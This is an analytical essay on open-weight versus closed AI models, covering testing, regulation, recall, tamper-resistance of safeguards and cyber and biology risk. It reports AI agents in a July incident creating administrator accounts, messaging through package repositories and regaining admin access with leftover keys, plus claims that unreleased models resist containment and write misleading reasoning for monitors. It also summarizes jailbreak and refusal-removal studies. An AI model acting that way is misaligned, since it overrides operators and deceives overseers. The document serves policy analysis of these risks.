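Kimi K3 is a more recent warning that testing a model doesn't show what others might later turn it into. In July, the British and American testers placed K3 well behind the leaders. Moonshot AI describes K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5, as a version of K3 with much more computing power spent on the later stages of training. The testers used different simulated networks for the two models, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, and few outsiders could afford training on that scale. But the K3 weights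 were public by August, and a well-funded group could have started from them too.

The tests can also cause the accidents they are supposed to prevent, as ExploitGym did in July. In worst-case testing, the developer not only weakens a model's refusals but also trains it to be more dangerous. In 2025, OpenAI's researchers gave the hacking version of gpt-oss access to the web and blocked pages that might contain solutions. They saw no cheating with the browser. That model was too weak at hacking to pose much danger, but the same setup would be reckless with a 2026 frontier model.

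A law that made such tests compulsory would lead to more of them, some at companies with less security expertise than OpenAI. Regulators could reduce the danger by requiring testers to work offline, as OpenAI has done for its frontier training since October. This does little to weaken a hacking test on a simulated network, but it might weaken a biology test more, because web searches helped improve gpt-oss's scores. Testers could give the model saved web pages instead.

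### Whether testing protects the large companies

Critics of mandatory testing suspect the motives of the companies that propose it. After Anthropic declined to sign the open letter, people including the White House AI adviser David Sacks accused it of using safety to defend its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Amodei acknowledges that a ban on Chinese open-weight models would protect American AI companies from competition, but says this has never been his goal. He supports exempting less capable models from testing entirely, including those from startups and universities.

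A rule can protect large companies whatever its author intends, so the exemption is the more important part of this reply. The exemption would spare most small developers today, but it may not keep doing so as models improve. Wallace and colleagues thought that even small open models might eventually reach OpenAI's High level. If the threshold stays at a fixed level of danger, small developers will one day cross it and need the tests. If it rises with the frontier, they will stay exempt even though their models are as dangerous as those that first prompted the rule.

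A developer near the frontier should be able to afford testing. A study with the budget of the attacker OpenAI imagined would cost millions of dollars, while training a leading model costs hundreds of millions. Governments can also run the tests themselves, as they did for Kimi K3. Small developers would have more reason to fear delay and a regulator with the power to say no. A large company can wait three months for a decision more easily than a startup running out of money.

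### What the law would require

Members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals by early December 2026, none of which is law. The AI policy publication Transformer compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. For an open-weight model, the power to block is useful mainly before the weights are published.

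Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to what Amodei wants, because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards, so it would have to rely more on the regulator's power to block a model. Any American approval rule would have limited force against a company like Moonshot, which can publish its weights from Beijing.

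The third proposal, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. For a closed model, that liability would cover something like the attack on Hugging Face. It is harder to decide who should be liable when the weights are published, because one person might have retrained the model and another might be running it on their own computer. Few companies would risk publishing a capable model if the original developer had to pay for the harm, but otherwise the victim would have to find whoever ran the copy. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

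The European Union already has binding rules that treat an open-weight frontier model much like a closed one. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models that pose systemic risk, open or closed, to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, reduce the risks they find, and report serious incidents. It does not require them to get approval before release.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. Özcan and colleagues report that, because a model is hard to monitor once its weights are public, the code encourages developers of open-weight models to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the people who build on the model. Mistral had reportedly committed to the code by then, so outsiders can judge Large 4 against it.

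If a model still proves dangerous, Article 93 of the Act lets the European Commission ask its developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The developer of an open-weight model could comply only in part, because it has no control over copies that people have already downloaded.

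## Whether a failure can be fixed after release

When someone finds a dangerous flaw in a model, the flaw can go on causing failures until people have repaired or switched off every copy in use. Supporters of open weights may be right that publication helps outsiders find flaws, but it also leaves the developer relying on each operator to install a repair. The developer of a closed model can install one for everyone at once.

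### Repairing a closed model

A closed developer can retrain a faulty model and replace it on its servers for every customer. Retraining takes time and can introduce new faults, so the developer may change a filter first. Anthropic, for example, intends the filters around Claude Fable 5 to block all requests for certain kinds of help, including help with ransomware or sabotaging power and water systems. It can tighten those filters without changing the weights. If that isn't enough, the developer can shut the model down.

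OpenAI's response to the July attack shows how long a shutdown can take. In the first hours of 20 July, responders cleaned up the computers around the models, removing 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabling 311 package repositories that agents had used for messages. The same day, OpenAI blocked all runs of ExploitGym, the hacking test behind the attack.

OpenAI took longer to withdraw the research model that had done most of the damage. According to the company, by 23 July staff had reported that all work with that family of models had been shut down, and it had locked the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main research model and the models derived from it. On 29 July it shut down another checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training) from the same family, which staff had missed because it was little used. Although OpenAI controlled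 the machines involved and had teams from across the business working on the problem, it needed ten days from the alert of 19 July to find its last known copy.

Stopping a model also doesn't undo what its agents have done. On 19 July, agents running a different research model found key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, OpenAI's package store, and used it to regain administrator access. A full repair includes finding what the model left on other computers, no matter who runs it.

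OpenAI stopped the research model without first working out how to fix it. The ability to do this may be a closed developer's most useful power over a dangerous agent, since understanding a fault can take months. OpenAI is now building tools to halt all tests or all agents of a given type at once. Its staff are also supposed to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. Shutdown tools help only if they work when needed, and the automatic shutdown failed during the September escape.

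A closed developer can act much faster when it has to. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of a jailbreak. Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was but complied within hours, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*. About two weeks later the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to roughly 100 vetted American organisations, but Fable 5, which anyone could sign up for, stayed offline longer. The shutdown also affected customers who had done nothing wrong, including people who used the models to defend computer networks. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June, during the same two weeks, and no government could have withdrawn that model within hours.

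### Repairing an open-weight model

After the developer of an open-weight model publishes a repaired version, each operator has to hear about it, download it, check that it works with their software, and repeat any fine-tuning on the new weights.

The way developers publish models makes failures harder to fix after release. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) covers 52,227 model repositories and reports that many developers put a new release in a separate repository instead of updating the old one. An operator who checks the repository they downloaded from may therefore see no sign of a fix.

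Suppose people run 10,000 copies of a published model, and 90% of them get the repair. That leaves 1,000 faulty copies. If each copy makes 100 runs a month and the fault causes a failure once in 10,000 runs, failures drop from 100 a month to 10. For agents that stray against their operators' wishes, this is a big improvement, though a working repair to a closed model would have brought failures to zero.

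Misuse is different, because a hostile operator may want the flaw and will never install the repair. Suppose that 200 of the 10,000 copies belong to such people, and that each month half of the other operators who still have the old version switch to the new one. After t months,

faulty copies = 200 + 9,800 × (½)ᵗ.

That gives 1,425 faulty copies after three months, 353 after six and 202 after a year, and the number never falls below 200. If the operators of those 200 copies carry out nearly all the deliberate attacks, a repair that reaches 98% of copies prevents almost none of the attacks.

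Counting copies can also overstate the problem, because some copies are used more than others. In the SentinelLABS scan, a minority of the exposed servers produced most of the activity. A few hosting companies may handle most of the use of the largest models, and they could install a fix within days.

Nobody appears to have measured how long operators keep running outdated models, but some operators of ordinary software leave known bugs unfixed for years. In January 2017, almost three years after programmers fixed the Heartbleed bug, Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the internet, still found about 200,000 services that had it. That fix was small and free. A new version of a large model can take up terabytes and may behave differently in ways that break an operator's product, so operators have better reasons to put off updating.

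A developer can avoid part of this problem by finding and fixing flaws before release, so that every download includes the repairs. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026, releasing the weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai also trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Critics told them that such safeguards get harder to enforce once people can download and alter the model.

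### How well safeguards survive

The critics' objection also applies to repairs. If a developer trains a new version of a model to refuse something, an operator can install that version and then train the refusal away.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how well models' refusals survive alteration. They tried nine kinds of alteration on 21 open-weight models, searching over 40 combinations of settings for each kind. They scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how compliant, specific and convincing they were. An alteration counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a test of knowledge and reasoning, because an attacker has little use for a model that complies but can no longer reason. At least one alteration brought all 21 models above 0.74.

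Five of the 21 were versions of one Llama model that other researchers had hardened against tampering. Most did about as badly as the original. One, called TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the hardening had damaged the model. Even before any attack, it answered about 18% of the test questions correctly, compared with 45% for the original, though part of that drop came from answers in the wrong format.

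The defences did better against weaker attacks. Hossain and colleagues tried an attack with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. Once they had tuned a defence called Booster to resist it, the harmful score of one Qwen model fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, the tuned defences still left scores of 0.82 or more. Defences like these might protect a business that fine-tunes a model on data containing a few harmful examples, but they won't stop someone who sets out to remove the model's refusals.

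The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, which publicised the study in August 2026, oversells the sample. The models in the main tests had between 0.6 and 8 billion weights, none was near the frontier, and many were variants of the same few Llama and Qwen models. But when Hossain and colleagues tried some of the same alterations on models with 32 and 70 billion weights, those were about as easy to alter as the small ones.

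Some evidence also comes from a much larger model, GLM-5.3, which has 320 billion weights. After Anthropic's researchers removed its restrictions, it complied with every harmful request in one set of tests, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*.

### Altered models in circulation

Most people who want a model without refusals don't have to alter one themselves. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 models that people altered to remove refusals and uploaded to Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026. Others compressed and repackaged these to run on ordinary computers, adding 8,164 uploads, or about 2.4 for each altered model. Altering a model also became easier in November 2025, when an automated tool appeared. People uploaded about 89 newly altered models a month before then and about 338 a month afterward.

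An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), counted 11,598 altered models with an average of 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million downloads in total. Far fewer people were involved, since one person or program can download the same file many times. A few very popular models also raise the average. The two studies defined and counted altered models differently, so their totals don't show a trend.

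Removing an altered model from Hugging Face doesn't fully recall it, because repackaged versions remain under other accounts and on other sites. 10a Labs concludes that the supply resists enforcement, but its own figures suggest that acting against a handful of accounts could remove a large share of what a casual user would find. Three accounts had posted 52% of the repackaged copies. One of them, with 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face.

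Hugging Face's rules prohibit models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, but a model without refusals isn't necessarily designed for either. The developer of one tool for removing refusals told Stokel-Walker that the tool simply turns a model into "an answering machine". Stokel-Walker found that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "uncensored" in July. In early October it took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had advertised for cyberattacks. In November similar models were still available, some from the same maker. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one and left the others.

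How people use these models is less clear than how many there are. 10a Labs found 1,643 software projects on GitHub that were built around altered models or recommended them. It classed 25% as explicitly malicious, meaning designed for purposes like fraud or hacking, and the rest as ambiguous. Many were ordinary chatbots. The most common altered models had only 3 to 8 billion weights, which limits the harm they can do.

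But altered versions of stronger models appear quickly. Within a week of Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Stokel-Walker found an "unrestricted" version on Hugging Face. This alteration may have added little danger, because the official version had refused none of the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tasks.

### How often people get past closed safeguards

People get past the safeguards of closed models too, so evidence about open-weight models means little unless it is compared with evidence about closed ones. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) tested eight open-weight models without altering them. A single hostile prompt succeeded 13% of the time on average. Conversations of several turns succeeded 64% of the time, ranging from 26% for a small Google model to 93% for Mistral Large 2.

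Chang and colleagues work for Cisco, which sells products that protect AI models, and they used a language model to judge the answers. They tested no closed models, so their results can't show that open ones are worse. They cite research by Nasr and colleagues in which attackers who adapted to their target succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of 12 defences. Some of the weakness therefore seems to come from language models in general and not from publishing their weights.

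*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) offers a more direct comparison. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. Two weeks of testing before release had evidently not produced safeguards that could withstand these techniques.

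Anthropic competes with Z.ai and its own staff chose the attacks, which weakens this comparison. Anthropic has also had the chance to protect Claude against techniques it knows about. CAISI, a government body that does not sell models, gives a milder judgment in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which describes the previous version's performance on safeguards and security as mixed.

Other evidence counts against closed models. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that when Anthropic tested its own models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, they knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons in some settings where they operated a computer. The June dispute over Mythos 5 and Fable 5 also began with a jailbreak.

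No one has published a reliable overall rate of successful attacks on the safeguards of either closed or open-weight models, and the rate depends heavily on who is attacking and how hard they try. The evidence so far suggests that a well-defended closed model's safeguards are considerably harder to bypass than an open-weight model's, but it does not suggest that the closed model is safe.

The larger difference is how long a jailbreak keeps working. Suppose someone finds a new jailbreak for a closed model every four weeks, and the developer blocks each one after a week. People then have a working jailbreak about a quarter of the time. With an open-weight model, a jailbreak that works on a downloaded copy will keep working on that copy unless its operator blocks it.

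### Repairs that operators make themselves

Supporters of openness can reply that an operator with the weights doesn't have to wait for the developer. The operator can retrain the model, add a filter or go back to an older version on the day they learn of a flaw. Perplexity, for instance, could retrain the published R1 model to remove its censorship without having to persuade DeepSeek to do it. A customer of a closed model can add a filter or restrict what an agent may do, but usually can't change the model. If the developer doesn't think the behaviour is a fault, or has moved on to a newer product, the customer may never get a repair.

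Central control can also spread a fault as fast as a repair. For example, the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 had reached users through an ordinary update. An operator who keeps a downloaded model gets no surprise updates and can test a new version before switching.

The people who repackage altered models could also spread repaired ones. One of the three largest repackagers has converted more than 26,000 models, most of them ordinary ones. If someone published a good repair for a popular model, repackagers might produce laptop versions without any help from the developer.

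Repairing a model takes skill, which weakens this reply. Even retraining on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards, as Hossain and colleagues confirmed, and a hospital or a small business probably couldn't check for such side effects. Fifty operators might also produce fifty different repairs, and nobody would know which ones worked. Researchers have developed methods for restoring safety after harmful fine-tuning, but Hossain and colleagues point out that these assume one company controls the fine-tuning.

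Publishing the weights gives a capable operator more ways to protect itself than a closed developer's customer has. It doesn't help someone whose server is attacked by another operator's unrepaired copy.

### Keeping dangerous abilities out of the weights

If repairs can't reach hostile operators, developers can try to publish weights that don't contain the dangerous ability. A developer has to plan this before training, so it can't help with models that are already public.

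The simplest method is to filter dangerous material out of the training data. According to Casper and colleagues, removing the material for a whole field of science seems to give lasting protection, while removing narrower scientific topics does not. Results also depend on how developers filter, since filtering reduced knowledge of biological threats in some models but made no clear difference to gpt-oss.

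The computing needed to filter training data is probably not the main obstacle. One filtering system that Casper and colleagues describe used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, although it also removed many harmless documents. Mistakes can take more computing to fix, because a developer may discover that a filter has failed only at the end of a long training run and may then have to start again. It is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each document, need stricter filters, or whether a model could work out dangerous knowledge from the harmless texts that the filter let through.

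Filtering also deprives everyone of the knowledge, including vaccine researchers. A newer approach, modular training, tries to keep the knowledge in a part of the model that the developer can delete. In his July statement for Anthropic, Dario Amodei mentioned this research as a promising way to make open-weight models safer. Anthropic had collaborated on it with the company AE Studio, according to a note added to the statement.

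*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAM, a method that adds a small group of extra weights, called a module, to each layer of the model for every sensitive field. The model learns from ordinary text in the usual way. When it trains on a text about virology, it uses both its general weights and the virology module to predict the next word, but the training mostly adjusts the module. Knowledge of virology therefore collects there, and the developer can delete the module before publishing the weights. Switching it off would not be enough, because anyone with the weights could switch it on again.

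The sensitive knowledge is not completely separated from the general weights. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the general weights as frozen while the model learns from sensitive text, but in the more realistic of its experiments, training still adjusted them on about half of the batches of such text. Roland and colleagues allow this because it makes the model better at the sensitive subject when the module is in place, although it also lets more of the knowledge leak into the general weights.

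The researchers scored each model on how well it predicts text. A score of 1 means that it predicts as well as an ordinary model trained on everything, and 0.6 means that it predicts as well as the ordinary model did after 60% of its training. In a first experiment with children's stories, they deleted the GRAM module for stories about deadlines. The model then scored 0.61 on such stories, and a model trained with those stories filtered out scored 0.65. On general stories, GRAM models scored 0.94. So GRAM removed about as much ability as filtering did and did little damage elsewhere. But neither method brought the score close to zero, because a model that has read thousands of other stories can still predict much of a story about a deadline.

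The second experiment used a model with 800 million weights and four fields: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. Deleting a module again worked about as well as filtering. Roland and colleagues then simulated an attack by fine-tuning the model on about half a million tokens (words or parts of words) from the missing field. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering did, and much better than a method that tries to erase knowledge after training.

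Half a million tokens is about one-eightieth of the original training data on each field. An attacker with a collection of virology papers could use far more, and Roland and colleagues expect such an attacker to recover part of the ability, even from a model trained on filtered data. Deleting a module therefore makes the attacker do more work, and the important measure for an open release is how much work it adds.

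GRAM's main advantage over filtering is lower training cost. A single training run with four modules gives the developer 16 possible versions of the model, with each field present or absent, while filtering would need a separate run for each version. The developer could publish the version with all four modules deleted and offer the complete one to approved laboratories through its own servers. GRAM also removed abilities far more completely than filtering when only part of the sensitive text was labeled, and a developer is unlikely to label all of it correctly.

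The largest GRAM model had 5 billion weights, while GLM-5.3 has 320 billion. The difference between having a module and lacking it grew with model size, which is encouraging, but Anthropic has not tried the method at frontier scale or used it in any Claude model. Anthropic also acknowledges that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge to separate.

Hacking is probably one of them, and the second experiment did little to test it. The cybersecurity module was trained on academic papers, while the general weights were trained on a large collection of ordinary code. Deleting the module made the model worse at predicting the text of security papers, but nobody measured whether it would also have made a capable agent worse at breaking into a server.

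*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a similar idea to models made up of many smaller networks, called experts. Many of the largest open-weight models have this design, in which a router sends each piece of text to certain experts. The method directs dangerous subjects to a few chosen experts and continues to do so during later training, so that new dangerous knowledge collects in the same place. The developer removes those experts before publishing the model and can keep the full version for authorised users, though that version would still be a target for theft.

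Even if these methods work at scale, they would probably not have prevented the July attack. They remove knowledge of a subject, but the attack happened mainly because the models were willing to attack strangers' computers. Casper and colleagues report that filtering gives no lasting protection against simpler tendencies, such as a readiness to comply with harmful requests. Filtering also would not remove habits that a model picks up from training rewards, as OpenAI suspects its research model did. A developer could try to make such an agent harmless by removing its hacking skills, but that would make the agent worse at the programming and security work people want it for.

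## How much risk a release adds

A developer can't recall published weights and may be unable to remove a dangerous ability from them, so it has to estimate the harm before release. Supporters and opponents of open weights often disagree about that harm because they compare the release with different alternatives. Opponents tend to compare a criminal who has the new model with the same criminal without it, while supporters point out that the criminal already has search engines, hacking tools and older models.

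In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out a method for making this comparison, and the NTIA took a similar approach later that year. They ask for the marginal risk of a release:

marginal risk = risk if the developer publishes the weights − risk if it keeps them private.

Assessing both risks means taking into account the models, tools and defences that already exist. An assessor names a specific threat, then estimates how serious it is without open models and how well existing defences cope with it. The assessor then looks for evidence of what open models add and asks how easily defenders could respond. When Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to earlier studies of misuse, they found that the research could not show how much risk open models added.

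### Why the comparison changes the answer

In an invented example, criminals without AI would carry out 100 serious attacks a year on small hospitals. The open-weight models already available raise that to 150, and closed models that criminals can sometimes trick raise it to 160. A developer now wants to publish a model that would raise it to 200.

| What the release is compared with | Attacks in a year without the release | Attacks with it | Added attacks |
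|---|---|---|---|
| A world without AI | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Existing open-weight models only | 150 | 200 | 50 |
| Existing open-weight and closed models | 160 | 200 | 40 |
| The same, but a rival publishes an equal model after three months | 190 | 200 | 10 |

The first comparison measures what AI as a whole has done to hospitals, so it doesn't help a developer decide whether to publish this model. The second wrongly leaves out closed models. Realistically, the release adds 40 attacks if rivals publish nothing, or 10 if they are about to publish too. But if hospitals used the new model to fix enough security holes to prevent 50 of the 200 attacks, 150 would remain, ten fewer than if the developer and its rivals had published nothing.

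Developers should be careful with the last comparison. Suppose two developers each expect the other to publish. Each can truthfully say that its own release adds few attacks, yet there would be 40 fewer attacks a year if both held back. A government with power over both should therefore use the larger number.

Michael Frank, a visiting fellow at the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, relies on this kind of comparison in *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI*. He argues that foreign open models will remain available whatever the United States does to its own developers. That is a good argument about a model like Amazon's Ergo, which came out four weeks after the more capable Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it doesn't work for a model that would be the strongest anyone could download.

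Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that a weaker model criminals can run in private matters more to them than a stronger closed one. He thinks most cybercrime isn't held up by any single hard task. Agents could help with many ordinary tasks, such as breaking into a network, staying there and spreading across it, while a person checks in occasionally. For such criminals, the useful comparison for a new open-weight model is the best model they can already run in private, even if Anthropic sells a much better closed one.

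### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, measures the time gap between open-weight and closed models. He counts back from the day a model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high on a common index of general ability.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking instead. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, uses 70 short tasks and several simulated networks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* relies on an index of hacking ability from the research group Epoch AI.

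| Ability | Open-weight model | Gap | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 71 days | Raschka |
| General | DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | 130 days | Raschka |
| General | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 95 days | Raschka |
| General | Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | 64 days | Raschka |
| General | Amazon Ergo (December 2026) | 175 days | Raschka |
| Hacking | Models from January to September 2025 | 6–10 months | AISI |
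| Hacking | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 4–7 months | AISI |
| Hacking | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | 6–7 months | Barry |

In December, AISI judged that its July estimate had "broadly held". Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 after about five months, from June to November, so Scott Alexander's figure of about six months in *Open Questions On Open Weights* is close for hacking. It is too long for general ability, where the best open-weight model is about three months behind.

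These numbers depend heavily on the test. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5. But Z.ai had trained the model to find flaws, using practice hacking tasks. On AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was four months behind on the short tasks and nearly seven months behind on a simulated network, where an agent has to complete many steps in sequence.

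Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, suggests in *Import AI 465* that open-weight models can look strong on tests yet sometimes cope less well with tasks unlike those they trained on. Anthropic competes with the makers of these models. AISI is more cautious than Clark. It had few networks to test on, and it couldn't tell whether the models got stuck because they lacked hacking skill or because they couldn't keep a long plan going. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so they may be slightly closer to the frontier than it found.

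Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against using the same tests to compare models across several years, because each test suits the models of its own era. For instance, once all the leading models score near 100% on an old test, their scores no longer show a gap in ability, even if a large one remains.

All of these measurements compare open-weight models with closed models that people can use. danielms (2026), who works at a company that serves open-weight models, argues in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* that the models companies keep for their own use are far ahead and that this gap is probably widening. This is consistent with Raschka's point that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Kimi K3.1 Pro can be close to the models Anthropic sells and still be much further behind the ones it uses internally.

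The gap in ability can also grow while the gap in months stays the same. If ability doubles every six months, a model that is six months behind has half the ability of the leader. If ability starts doubling every three months, a model six months behind has a quarter.

### What defenders can do with the time

The gap between restricted and open-weight models gives defenders time to prepare. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. About five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the same researchers judged that GLM-5.3 had a similar ability to build complete attacks on its own.

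Publishing today's best model adds more risk than publishing last year's. If a developer releases a model with last year's abilities, defenders have had a year to prepare, and an equally good open-weight model is probably already available. If OpenAI or Anthropic published its current best model, attackers would get it on the same day as most defenders.

Kimi K3 was an intermediate case in July. CAISI notes that four publicly available closed models had already completed the simulated network attack that K3 managed once in ten attempts, and the best of them succeeded six or seven times out of ten. But K3 was the first model with this ability that anyone outside the closed models' developers could run unsupervised.

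A closed model's lead over open-weight models helps only if defenders finish their work before the lead ends. If finding a flaw takes a month, writing and testing a fix takes two, and users take another two to install it, a five-month lead leaves no time to spare. Defenders outside the closed developer's programme may not be able to start until an open-weight model is released.

### Stronger models inside the companies

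Some defenders of open weights reply that the strongest and least tested models are inside closed companies. The July attack supports their argument, because OpenAI's unreleased research model did most of the damage.

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published in November, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the two companies' internal debates. They told her that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these can be released safely. They also said that the models have become difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the monitors. Some employees fear that executives will put profit ahead of safety.

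Outsiders can't easily check what anonymous employees say, but they can see some of what the unreleased models have done. An Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years.

Companies also use models that they keep internal. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic used "heavily" for coding, agent work and generating data but had no plans to sell. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

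It is harder to show that these models are the least tested. The companies test them, and the results sometimes delay a release. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level in its safety framework. But outsiders have far less chance to test a model that a company never plans to release.

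Even if the claim is entirely true, it doesn't make publishing a weaker model any safer. The danger from OpenAI's internal models exists whether or not Moonshot publishes Kimi, so it appears in both halves of the marginal-risk formula and cancels out. The claim does matter for what governments should tackle first. danielms wants them to stop frontier development and argues that this doesn't require banning open-weight models, because current ones are too weak to start improving themselves and laboratories behind the frontier lack the computing power to use them for that purpose.

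A closed model can also get out if someone steals it. A thief who copies the weights has the same control over them as someone who downloads an open-weight model, but outside researchers can't study them and defenders can't use them. The RAND Corporation's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) lists 38 ways to attack a company that holds such weights. In 2023 Meta offered its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and somebody posted the weights online about a week later. In the July incident, agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, and anyone with that control might be able to copy weights stored there.

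Keeping a model's weights closed is less safe than it looks because they can be stolen. Suppose there is a 20% chance that someone steals them, and that theft would do half as much harm as publication because the thief would probably keep the model private. The expected harm from keeping the weights closed is then 10% of the harm from publishing them, and publication adds the other 90%. On these figures, the risk of theft is a stronger reason to improve security than to publish.

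Competitors can copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights by training their own model on its answers, a technique called distillation. In his July statement for Anthropic, Dario Amodei says distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of American ones and wants governments to crack down on it. If he is right, the gap depends partly on how well closed developers can stop rivals from collecting their models' answers.

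### Hacking

The open letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers is plausible for hacking. A software maker can search its own code for flaws before attackers do, and one fix protects everyone who installs it.

Equal access matters most to defenders whom closed companies overlook. The programmer antirez argues that volunteers who maintain open-source software miss bugs they could find if they were in a company's security programme, while attackers can retrain open-weight models for hacking. Hugging Face needed an open-weight model to analyse the July attack. Even Fasano and colleagues, who criticise the release of GLM-5.3, accept that defenders can use it too.

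However, attackers can learn about a flaw from the fix. Mozilla publishes the code of a security fix for its Firefox browser before the updated browser reaches users, a delay called the patch gap. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 used such fixes to work out the flaws and build working attacks on six recent Firefox releases. The model could do this on its own with about $1,000 of computing. Loading a web page was enough to let the attacker read any file on the user's computer and steal passwords saved in the browser.

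That result complicates the idea of a head start. Defenders who find flaws with a closed model publish fixes, and attackers can learn from each fix where to look. Defense One's *Attackers are targeting open-source AI just as Big Tech is embracing it* (2026) reports that after Anthropic gave Mythos to a small group of companies, the number of flaws researchers disclosed and the number of patches both quickly doubled. Stephen Schmidt, Amazon's chief security officer, told Defense One that developing a useful patch takes longer than finding the flaw. He expects the work to go on "forever", although his company signed the open letter.

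So an attacker has an advantage over a defender with the same model, because the attacker can use a flaw at once, while the defender has to write a fix, test it and wait for people to install it. Software makers can reduce that advantage by getting updates to users sooner after publishing a fix, but a small hospital with nobody to install the update will still be exposed. Julie Merz, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted in July that within a year ransomware would hit "every rural hospital/city council/etc at once". A social media post by an employee of a closed developer is weak evidence about timing, but she is probably right about who would suffer most.

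Cost matters as well as ability. AISI estimated from the developers' advertised prices that one long attempt on a simulated network cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could make 71 attempts with it for the price of one with Claude.

A Lawfare column calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and advises governments to prepare for a world in which everyone has a model like Mythos 5 on their desk. Preparing makes sense whether or not developers publish model weights. But even if such models eventually reach everyone, a delay of several months gives people more time to install fixes.

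### Biology

In biology, equal access would help defenders less. In his statement for Anthropic, Amodei worries that capable models may let people quickly turn viruses into pandemic weapons using widely available materials. He argues that defence would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that hurried COVID-19 vaccines into use. Giving defenders the same model would do little to shorten the time it takes to run trials, build factories and vaccinate people.

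Frank replies that information isn't the main obstacle for an attacker. Making a biological weapon also takes practical skill, a laboratory, equipment and materials, and the attacker has to get past purchasing controls and companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA. He adds that closed models offer much of the same written help, so Congress should strengthen biosecurity directly and leave open models alone.

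Access to materials and laboratories still limits attackers, but lack of skill limits them less than it used to. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that, in tests, models beat PhD-level experts at answering biology and chemistry questions and at troubleshooting failed experiments. Troubleshooting advice is close to the practical knowledge that Frank expects attackers to lack, though it doesn't replace hands-on laboratory practice.

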